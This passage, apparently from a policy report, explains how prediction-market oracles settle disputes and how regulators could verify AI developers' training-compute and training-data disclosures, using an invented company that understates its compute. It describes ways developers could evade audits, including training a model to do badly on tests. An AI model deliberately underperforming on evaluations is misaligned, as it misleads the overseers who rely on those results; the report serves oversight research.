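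2. When the answer seems clear, someone proposes it and puts up the bond. Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* gives the bond as $750 and the reward as $2.
3. Anyone can challenge the proposal during a set period, usually between two hours and two days. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back plus the reward.
4. A challenger puts up a bond too, and the dispute goes to people who have staked UMA tokens, which means depositing them in the voting system. The more tokens they have staked, the more their votes count.
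5. Voters submit hashed votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. An answer wins if it has the support of at least 65% of all staked tokens.
6. Whoever was wrong, the proposer or the challenger, loses their bond. Voters who backed the losing answer or didn't vote lose about 0.1% of their stake, which goes to the voters who backed the winner.

Polymarket adds a step in which the first dispute resets the question and lets someone propose an answer again. It also uses a newer version of the oracle that can restrict who may propose answers, according to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026).

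Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 in the blockchain records of 159,447 Polymarket proposals, or about 1%. Many involve simple mistakes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of the challenges they studied were to proposals submitted too early. UMA's voters can choose "too early" as an answer.

A low dispute rate doesn't show that the unchallenged answers were right, since the rate would also be low if nobody had checked them. Clark and his coauthors point out that dispute systems mostly deal with challenges to data, and that false data is accepted if nobody disputes it.

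### When a challenge pays

On UMA, a successful challenger receives half of the proposer's bond. With $750 bonds, Mia gains $375 if she challenges a proposal and wins, and loses $750 if voters reject her challenge. If *p* is her chance of winning, she makes money on average when:

*p* × 375 > (1 − *p*) × 750

This works out to *p* > 2/3 for any size of bond, as long as both sides put up the same amount. The cost of checking raises that threshold. If Mia spends $50 worth of time on a challenge, she needs to be about 71% sure.

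Her decision depends on her chance of winning the vote, which may be lower than her chance of being right. Suppose she is 90% sure a proposal is false but thinks voters reach the correct answer only 70% of the time. She wins if she and the voters are both right (63%) or both wrong (3%), a total chance of 66%. This is just short of two-thirds, so she should keep quiet even though the proposal is very probably false.

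The break-even odds are different for people with money on the outcome. A trader who would gain $10,000 from overturning an answer can expect to profit from a challenge with only a 7% chance of success. Such stakes give traders a good reason to watch for errors, but they also help dishonest proposers. A proposer who would make $10,000 from a false answer can expect to profit if it has more than about a 7% chance of going unchallenged, even if any challenge would succeed.

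### Escalating bonds and random juries

Augur, an older prediction market, lets people keep disputing an answer by staking more tokens. Each dispute must bring the total staked on the new answer to twice the total on the others. If someone has staked 100 tokens on "yes", a challenger needs 200 to switch the answer to "no". Supporters of "yes" then need another 300, and the next challenge takes 600. Augur pays the winners from the losers' stakes, so anyone confident of being right has a reason to keep staking.

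Clark and his coauthors describe a last resort for when the total stake in a market passes 2.5% of all Augur tokens. Every token holder must then stake on an answer within 60 days, and Augur can then split into rival versions, one for each answer. The designers expect traders to abandon any version that adopted a false answer, which would make its tokens worthless.

Kleros uses juries to resolve disputes for other projects. People stake tokens for a chance to serve, and the program draws jurors at random, with odds proportional to their stakes. Jurors look at the evidence and vote. Those in the majority earn fees, and those in the minority lose part of their stake. The losing side can pay for an appeal to a jury with twice as many members plus one, so a case might go from 3 jurors to 7 and then 15.

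Larger juries protect against an attacker with a minority of the tokens but help one with a majority. If everyone else votes truthfully, the attacker's chance of controlling a jury is:

| Jurors | Attacker has 30% of the stake | Attacker has 60% of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 7 | 13% | 71% |
| 15 | 5% | 79% |

UMA's single vote is quicker than Augur's rounds or Kleros's appeals. But Liu and colleagues note that it leaves no independent check if someone manipulates the vote.

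### Disputed results on Polymarket

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Its trading volume was about $7 million, but volume counts every sale, so the amount at stake was probably less. Someone proposed "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed, and someone else challenged the proposal. UMA's process accepted "yes" anyway, as Liu and colleagues recount. Polymarket called the situation "unprecedented" but did not refund the losers.

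Voters had public evidence in that case and still reached the wrong answer. In other cases, it is unclear what the question means. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the US and Iran. The two countries then announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. On June 15, 2026, the market was still in dispute, and nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. More facts about the agreement might not have settled whether it was permanent in the sense the bet required.

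Polymarket tries to address such problems by clarifying its rules. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications in the blockchain records, most issued after the question had gone to the oracle but before anyone proposed an answer. But new disputes keep arising. In early December 2026, a market on whether Bitcoin's anonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, had moved any coins went to final review after two challenges to "yes" proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026). That market's rules rely on Arkham, a data company, to identify Nakamoto's wallets.

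Many of the people who vote on these disputes also bet on Polymarket. Barron's (2026) looked at a random sample of 50 markets that UMA voters had settled over four months. In 36, some voters had active bets on the same market, and all of those voters voted the way they had bet. According to Webull's summary, a Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of UMA's active voters to Polymarket accounts. It also found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes, and that in nearly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake.

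The two newspapers' figures for conflicts of interest, 72% and almost 20%, cover different sets of disputes, and nobody can reliably link every anonymous wallet to its owner. Voting in line with a bet doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who honestly believes the answer is "no" would both bet on "no" and vote for it. But such a vote adds little independent evidence, and other bettors can't tell an honest voter from one protecting a bet.

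Polymarket describes UMA's voters as impartial on its website. It told the Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote, which is consistent with UMA's figure but doesn't measure how fair those votes are. One voter, who goes by "Scout", told the Journal that he routinely bets on disputes he helps decide, and defended the practice. In *Strange Judges*, readon points out that Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over results. In July 2026, Vigna reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

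### The price of a false answer

UMA fines a voter with $100,000 in staked tokens about $100 for a wrong vote, which wouldn't deter someone with a $10,000 bet on the same question. A majority that votes for a falsehood pays no fine, because UMA fines only the minority.

UMA relies instead on the value of its token. Voters have to wait a week to withdraw their stake, and the design assumes the token's price will fall sharply in that time if they have approved a falsehood. Suppose all the staked tokens are worth $30 million. Attackers need 65% of them, or $19.5 million worth. If the scandal halves the price, they lose $9.75 million, so the attack is profitable only if they can make more than that from false results. They could make a profit more likely by corrupting several markets at the same time, since the price would fall only once.

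This calculation depends on knowing what an attacker could gain. Clark and his coauthors argue that nobody can fully account for that gain, because some of the profit may come from outside the blockchain. For example, an attacker might have placed a bet elsewhere on the same event.

Liu and colleagues tested the condition on 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets, using the total value of open bets to estimate what an attacker could gain. In 24 of them, less than 1%, the possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. These markets had the most money at stake relative to the voting power available. The estimate is deliberately cautious, since an attacker would rarely hold every bet that a false result would pay.

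One proposal would keep voters' tokens locked after a vote so that anyone could appeal to a trusted reviewer. The result would stand, but the reviewer could confiscate the tokens of voters who had backed a falsehood and use them to compensate the losers. In simulations, a reward of about $120 attracted enough voters for 99% of the markets that had sufficient stake behind them, assuming that checking the answer cost each voter $1 on average. If checking cost $4, the same result took a reward of $480. The plan is affordable, but it depends on a reviewer who can establish the truth, so the hardest cases again rely on a trusted source.

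### Scoring reports without knowing the answer

Paying people when their reports match can also punish honest reporters who see something unusual. Suppose 90% of a booking site's hotels are clean and each guest judges correctly 80% of the time. A guest who judges a hotel dirty should still expect about a 62% chance that the next guest will report it clean. If the site pays only for matching reports, this guest can expect to earn more by lying.

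Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, corrects for this. It scores each report by how well it predicts what another person will say. In a simple version, the site pays more for matching on a rare answer. About 26% of guests will judge their hotel dirty, so two matching reports of "dirty" earn each guest $1 ÷ 0.26, or $3.85, while two of "clean" earn $1 ÷ 0.74, or $1.35. If the other guest is honest, the expected payments are:

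| What the guest saw | Reports "clean" | Reports "dirty" |
|---|---|---|
| A clean room | $1.06 | $0.83 |
| A dirty room | $0.83 | $1.48 |

Honest reports pay best in both rows, even though the site never learns whether the hotel was clean. The site does need to know how common each answer is, and the guests must have roughly the same expectations, judge the hotel independently and not collude. If everyone always reports "dirty", every report matches and each guest earns $3.85, more than three times the average for telling the truth.

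The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the payer to know how common each answer is. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

If 30% of people answer "yes" and everyone predicted that 20% would, "yes" scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41, and "no" scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.13. People also earn points for accurate predictions. The method relies on people's tendency to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Each person therefore expects the rest of the group to underestimate how common their true answer is, so they expect that answer to score best. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen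 or experienced. Here too, honesty is an equilibrium but not the only one.

Experiments have had mixed results. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had people play a repeated online game with peer prediction payments. Many players learned to coordinate on reports that carried no information, whereas most told the truth when their pay didn't depend on matching other players' reports. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their own conduct and told some of them that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the Bayesian truth serum. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The incentive seems to have made people more candid, but the researchers had no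 independent record of who had falsified data.

### Which facts these methods can reach

All of these designs need many reporters who can observe the fact, or at least good evidence of it. Election results and football scores usually meet this condition. UMA says it can verify real-world events only if there is public, credible evidence that voters can check independently. The reporters must also not collude, and corrupting the answer must cost more than it earns.

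A fact known only inside one organization does not meet this condition. Suppose someone asked UMA's voters whether Larkfield, the invented AI company, had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train its model. The true total was 10.9 × 10²⁵, but the only public figure is the 5.5 × 10²⁵ in Larkfield's report. Honest voters would look up that figure, answer "no" and collect their rewards for agreeing. Larger bonds or juries would not help, because everyone would be relying on the same false report.

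Larkfield's engineers could observe the chips directly, but a vote among them would have other problems. There are only a few of them, they know one another, and Larkfield controls their pay and jobs.

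## Reports of computing power used in training

Several laws apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so a developer that understates how much it used may avoid them.

### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model doesn't belong in this category. The act's basic duties apply to general-purpose models, which normally include any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models must document the computing power and energy they used and give those records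 to the EU's AI Office on request, although some open-source models are exempt.

EU lawmakers amended the act in May 2026. The changes address problems such as missing technical standards and difficulty setting up national regulators, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The 10²⁵ threshold was still in force in June 2026, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang.

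Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

The threshold in California's SB 53, 10²⁶ FLOP, is ten times the EU's. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and many don't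 begin until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The threshold helps determine which companies need an audit, so a developer that understated its compute could avoid the audit that might have revealed the understatement.

Even with its false total of 5.5 × 10²⁵, Larkfield would have to notify the European Commission.

Developers also need to know which computing to count. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) tells them to include, as a general rule, everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers the computing used to generate private training data, even data they threw away. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. Two people who agree on what every chip did could still calculate different totals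 if they disagree about which work to include.

### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it processes. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which makes six in all:

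training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside researchers for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses a more detailed calculation and gets 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of only about 6%. The short formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. This made little difference for Llama because most of its training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% used passages of 131,000.

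Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token, so the formula should count only those parameters.

The other method, which Larkfield used, starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the training run would have taken about 67 days.

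Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique, and because developers may be more willing to share their chip usage than the model's design or the size of its dataset. But the method can't easily separate two tasks that share a chip, and it misses work on machines the developer doesn't control. They recommend that regulators require estimates from both methods.

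### How a false total could go unnoticed

The Commission lets developers use any method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ might therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

Outsiders have to allow for a wider margin, because the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two even when nobody is cheating. Suppose a regulator knows that a developer used 6,500 H100 chips for 80 days. At full speed, they could have performed 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues put typical utilization for language models at between 20% and 60%, which leaves a wide range of possible totals:

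| Average utilization | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 20% | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 40% | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 60% | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If the chips averaged 40% but the developer reported 20%, it would declare half the true total and stay just below the EU threshold. That would break the Commission's 30% rule, but the declared figure would not look unusual. A regulator with accurate information about the model and its data could calculate 1.8 × 10²⁵ with the other formula. However, the two methods could also differ by that much when a developer reports honestly. Erben and colleagues suggest treating the estimates as evidence of a violation if they differ by more than a factor of ten.

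The developer also supplies the numbers for both formulas, so the two results could agree and both be wrong. The study concludes that comparing a developer's own estimates is practical but "would not allow for detection of fraudulent reporting." The comparison can still catch honest errors, such as a wrong utilization figure copied from a planning document.

### Evidence the developer doesn't write

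Erben and colleagues also discuss several outside sources that regulators could use. Most of them give an upper limit on how much computing a company could have done, but don't show how much went into a particular model.

| Source | What it can show | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | The most computing a customer could have done on rented chips | The cloud company |
| Electricity use | Roughly how many chips were running and for how long | The utility, or the developer if it reports its own use |
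| Chip sales | How much computing power a buyer could own | Chip makers and sellers |
| Satellite images | Where large data centers are and roughly how big | Whoever operates the satellites |
| Benchmark scores | A rough estimate of the computing behind a model | Whoever runs the tests |
| Whistleblowers | Possibly the true figure, or a run the developer never declared | Individual employees |

Cloud records are among the most useful, because cloud companies already track their customers' usage for billing. A customer that rents tens of thousands of closely connected chips for two months is probably training a large model. But a developer could divide its work among several cloud companies, so each would record only part of the total. Also, about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, where EU regulators would have trouble demanding the records.

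A cloud company's records are much weaker evidence if the same business develops the AI. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and runs Google Cloud, so a regulator using Google Cloud's records would still be relying on Google's own account. Google also designs many of its own AI chips, which makes records from outside chip sellers less informative. The regulator would need evidence from someone else, such as the electricity supplier.

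An electricity meter measures the electricity used by everything in the building, including computing unrelated to training. Even if training were the only activity, the reading wouldn't show exactly how many useful operations the chips performed.

Chip sales are more useful for checking the reports of small companies than those of large ones. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, they could perform 4.4 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for 44 training runs at California's threshold. Knowing how many chips Meta owns therefore does little to narrow down how much computing power it used to train any one model. A company with 1,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach even the EU's threshold. A regulator that also knew the company rented no chips could rule out a claim that it had trained a much larger model in a few weeks.

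Satellite images could help regulators find undeclared data centers. Erben and colleagues consider this monitoring intrusive and suggest it may be best kept as a last resort for developers suspected of persistent fraud.

Benchmark scores are useful because a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute deserves a closer look. But its developer may have found a more efficient way to train it, and such improvements keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests.

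Whistleblowers could provide the most direct evidence. Somebody at Larkfield ran the missing reinforcement learning stage and would know that the report left it out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use. Their effectiveness is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the organization.

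### The argument over DeepSeek's figures

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model that put the cost of training at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the full cost of developing the model. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. That estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's figure, which covers only the rental value of a single training run.

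DeepSeek also published enough detail for outsiders to estimate V3's training compute. It reported 14.8 trillion training tokens and 37 billion active parameters, so the first formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For the hardware method, it reported 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with about the same peak speed. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 10²⁵ operations in that time. The two estimates match if the chips averaged 33% of full speed, which is within the normal range.

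DeepSeek's account is therefore plausible but unproven. Anyone could check the number of parameters, because the company released the model, but the numbers of tokens and chip-hours came only from DeepSeek. The company did much of the arithmetic in a shorter number format, which roughly doubles the chips' maximum speed. If the chips had averaged 50% of that maximum, the same hours would have been enough for 10²⁵ operations, three times the first estimate.

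In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in the journal *Nature* that the extra training it used to build R1, a reasoning model, from V3 had cost $294,000, or about 5% of the figure for V3. Erben and colleagues cite an earlier outside estimate that this training took up about 20% of R1's compute budget. The estimate may have been too high, or the two figures may measure different things. Outsiders can't tell from the published documents alone.

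### Re-running parts of the training

Re-execution would let an auditor check a developer's account by repeating some of the work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe re-running part of a declared workload in a data center that both sides trust. Applied to a training run, it could work like this:

1. The developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals during training. It logs a hash of each snapshot, along with hashes of the data and the program.
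2. After the developer has committed to these records, the auditor picks some segments at random. Each segment is the training between one snapshot and the next.
3. The auditor loads the snapshot at the start of each chosen segment and repeats the training from there.
4. If the result matches the next snapshot, the developer described that segment correctly.

The auditor needs to repeat only a small part of the run. If 5% of the segments are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. In a run with 10,000 segments, repeating those 60 would take 0.6% of the original computing.

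Saving snapshots of a model takes a lot of storage. One snapshot of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 would need about 8,100 terabytes. The chips must also carry out operations in a fixed order, since otherwise small rounding differences would make honestly reported results look false. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that fixing the order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips.

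If Larkfield had trained its model this way, an auditor could count the operations in a few segments and multiply by the number of segments. The original run would come to 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 5.5 × 10²⁵. The auditor could also compare the last declared snapshot with the model Larkfield released, which would differ because the reinforcement learning stage had changed it. But re-execution wouldn't reveal another model that Larkfield had trained and never mentioned, because the auditor can draw only from segments Larkfield listed.

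As in the Benaloh challenge, the commitment comes before the random choice, and the list of segments serves as the ballot manifest. An auditor can be more reliable than voters because the number of checks doesn't depend on thousands of people choosing to do them.

The biggest difference from an election audit is that an auditor who finds a wrong figure may be unable to correct it. A full hand count can replace a wrong vote total, but repeating an entire training run would cost about as much as the original, which published estimates put at $60 million to $120 million for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. Unlike hand-marked ballots, the snapshots also come from the party being audited. The auditor can test whether the declared program and data produce them, but Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool such tests is an unsolved problem.

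It may be just as difficult to find a computer that both sides trust, a requirement that Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order." The developer won't want its model and data to leak, and the auditor won't want to use a machine that the developer could have tampered with.

### Network taps, attested chips and zero-knowledge proofs

A network tap records the data moving between computers. Large training runs use many chips that constantly exchange results, so a tap can produce a second record of the run as it happens. If the auditor controls the tap, this record serves much like paper ballots in an election. The auditor could then re-run some of the declared work and check whether it produces the recorded traffic.

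*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system of this kind that could be added to existing data centers fairly quickly. The developer and the auditor would each supply a computer they trust, repeat the work on both, and compare the results, so they would not need to find one machine that satisfies everyone. The system is still a proposal, and Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the method of analyzing data from them as unfinished work.

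Taps mainly verify the declared run. They could also expose undeclared work in the same data center, since unexplained traffic would appear in the record. But a tap between servers doesn't record traffic between chips in the same server, and it reveals nothing about data centers without taps.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip's work and signs statements about it. The processors in a data center could combine their results to show, for example, that a developer had trained a model with less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure.

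These chips could also help rule out an undeclared run by showing that nobody had used a particular group of them to train a model above the limit, but they couldn't show this for chips outside the group. Users would have to trust the case, the second processor and their makers, which is why Petrie and colleagues want the design to be public.

Estimates of when such hardware could be ready vary. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could take less than two years to design and test, and that data centers could add it to chips they already had. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom chips for verification to take six to ten years. The longer estimate includes manufacturing, certification and installation, so the two are not directly comparable.

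A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it followed a declared training procedure without revealing the model's design. Until recently, this seemed far too expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that it would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. They think they can reduce the extra cost during training to between 2% and 10%, or $2 million to $10 million for a run that costs $100 million. Most of this extra cost would come from making the chips calculate in a fixed order.

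The developer would save money by proving only a random sample of the operations. It would log hashes of its intermediate results as it trained, and the auditor would later choose which ones to check. Checking 4,605 randomly chosen results from a large set would almost certainly reveal a problem that affected 1% of them. The developer could also commit in advance to a maximum number of FLOP. Each proof would add to a running total, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof once the total exceeded the limit.

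The design also needs network taps, because a developer could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened. The researchers write, "Without an independent witness, all commitments are trainer-produced." Cryptography can show that the hashes fit the declared procedure, but an outside record is needed to connect them to what ran on the chips.

Most of these figures are estimates, because nobody has built the full system. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expected a working proof of concept to take about 36 months and listed 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, training across several data centers, or reinforcement learning, so it would not have covered the stage that Larkfield left out. Even a complete proof would verify only the declared run, so a developer could still leave another run unreported.

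### Accounting for every chip

Compute accounting is a way to detect undeclared training by adding up all the work a company's chips did and comparing the total with what they could have done. Scher and Thiergart describe a data center whose operator keeps a register of its work, lets others verify the entries, and then shows that the chip-hours not in the register are too few for a forbidden training run.

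Suppose an auditor examines 200 days at Larkfield's data center. With 16,000 chips, Larkfield had 76.8 million chip-hours available.

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Original training run | 38.4 |
| Answering customers' questions | 10.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 6.2 |
| Unexplained | 22.2 |
| Total available | 76.8 |

At 50% utilization, the unexplained hours would be enough for 4.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Added to the 6.9 × 10²⁵ from the original run, these could put the model above California's threshold. This doesn't prove that Larkfield used the hours for training, but the company would have to explain what the chips were doing.

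Larkfield might claim that the chips had been answering customers' questions. The auditor would then have to check those entries too, perhaps by re-running some of the answers or comparing the hours with customers' bills. Power readings might help, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power use alone what chips are doing if a well-resourced government were trying to disguise it. A company would probably have fewer ways to disguise it, but the auditor would face the same basic difficulty.

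The margin of error also matters more for larger companies. If a company has 350,000 H100s and an auditor can't account for 1% of their time over a year, the company could have used that time for a training run of about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization, more than four times the EU threshold. For a company with 16,000 H100s, the same 1% would allow only about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

As with ballots, the auditor also needs an independent count of the chips. Inspectors could start with existing methods, such as visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure nobody removes them. They would need the company's permission or a legal right to enter.

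The calculation would leave out chips at any site the company hadn't declared. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for the known ones. Regulators would have to find those chips through sales records, intelligence agencies or someone who had worked at the site.

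## Reports of training data

A regulator could account for every chip Larkfield owns and still not know what text the company had trained on. Training on a million novels takes the same amount of computing whether they came from a publisher under license or from a pirate site.

### The EU's form

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must use.

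| Section of the form | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | The developer, the model, and a broad size range for each kind of data |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, and a general description of the rest |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rights holders, and the names of other private datasets if they are publicly known |
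| 2.3 Crawled data | The names of its crawlers (programs that copy web pages), the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on users' activity, and from which services |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which AI models generated training material |
| 2.6 Other sources | Anything else, such as scanned documents or answers it paid people to write |
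| 3. Processing | How it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content |

An honest developer can leave out much of its training data. It has to name a public dataset only if the dataset is large, meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. For a developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the cutoff would be 300 billion tokens. At about 130,000 tokens per book, a collection of two million books could go unnamed. A developer that crawled a million domains would list 100,000 of them, and the owners of the other 900,000 couldn't tell from the list that their domains had been crawled. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary.

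It is also unclear how to rank the domains. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) points out that a developer could make one list for text, images and video combined, which might leave out sites that supplied most of the images. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* says that the form doesn't specify whether to measure size in bytes, tokens or something else.

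Developers must fill in the form accurately and in good faith. The EU's AI Office can check whether they have completed it correctly, demand corrections and impose fines. But the Commission says the office will supervise "without performing a work-by-work assessment" or checking whether a developer used specific content. According to WilmerHale, the office can still act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent experts.

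### Grading the first summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the five public summaries of training content they could find by January 12, 2026. They broke the summary form into 242 items and gave each item 1, 0.5 or 0 points, with more weight on the important items. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores. They combined the results into one score for transparency and another for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights.

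| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft's document resembled the form but wasn't labeled as a public summary. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information. The researchers found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

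These grades measure how well developers completed the form. One of the criteria is "correctness", but the researchers scored the documents without comparing them with the training data. They also left follow-up questions that didn't apply out of the scoring, which was fair to developers that had nothing to report. Bielik's developers reported crawling and lost points for how they described it. If Larkfield had crawled millions of sites and falsely answered "no", it would have lost no points on the follow-up questions.

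*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares data disclosures to nutrition labels. A laboratory can buy a food and test it against its label, but someone who downloads a model doesn't get the training data needed to check the disclosure.

### Since enforcement began

Five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version. The archive's contents change with each update, so outsiders couldn't look up which pages were included. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

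Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. The office also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowing. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had not published the form. A company that doesn't answer can be fined.

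The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, now includes 80 training data summaries, along with 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it. Small open-source developers have the best grades. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one public dataset, Common Crawl. It lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals" instead of domain names. It gives the period of crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026 and names one crawler, GPTBot. OpenAI didn't exist until December 2015, so either someone else collected the earliest pages or the dates refer to something other than the period of crawling. The summary doesn't include enough information to tell which.

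In November, Germany and ten other EU countries urged the Commission to propose new copyright legislation for AI, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026).

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since January 2022. It therefore applied to older models sooner than the EU rule, which gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

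AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must give the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected and first used them, and whether it bought or licensed any. It must also state whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material. The EU form doesn't directly cover the question about copyright. However, AB 2013 doesn't require a list of domains, so a developer could answer "yes" to that question without telling authors whether their work was included.

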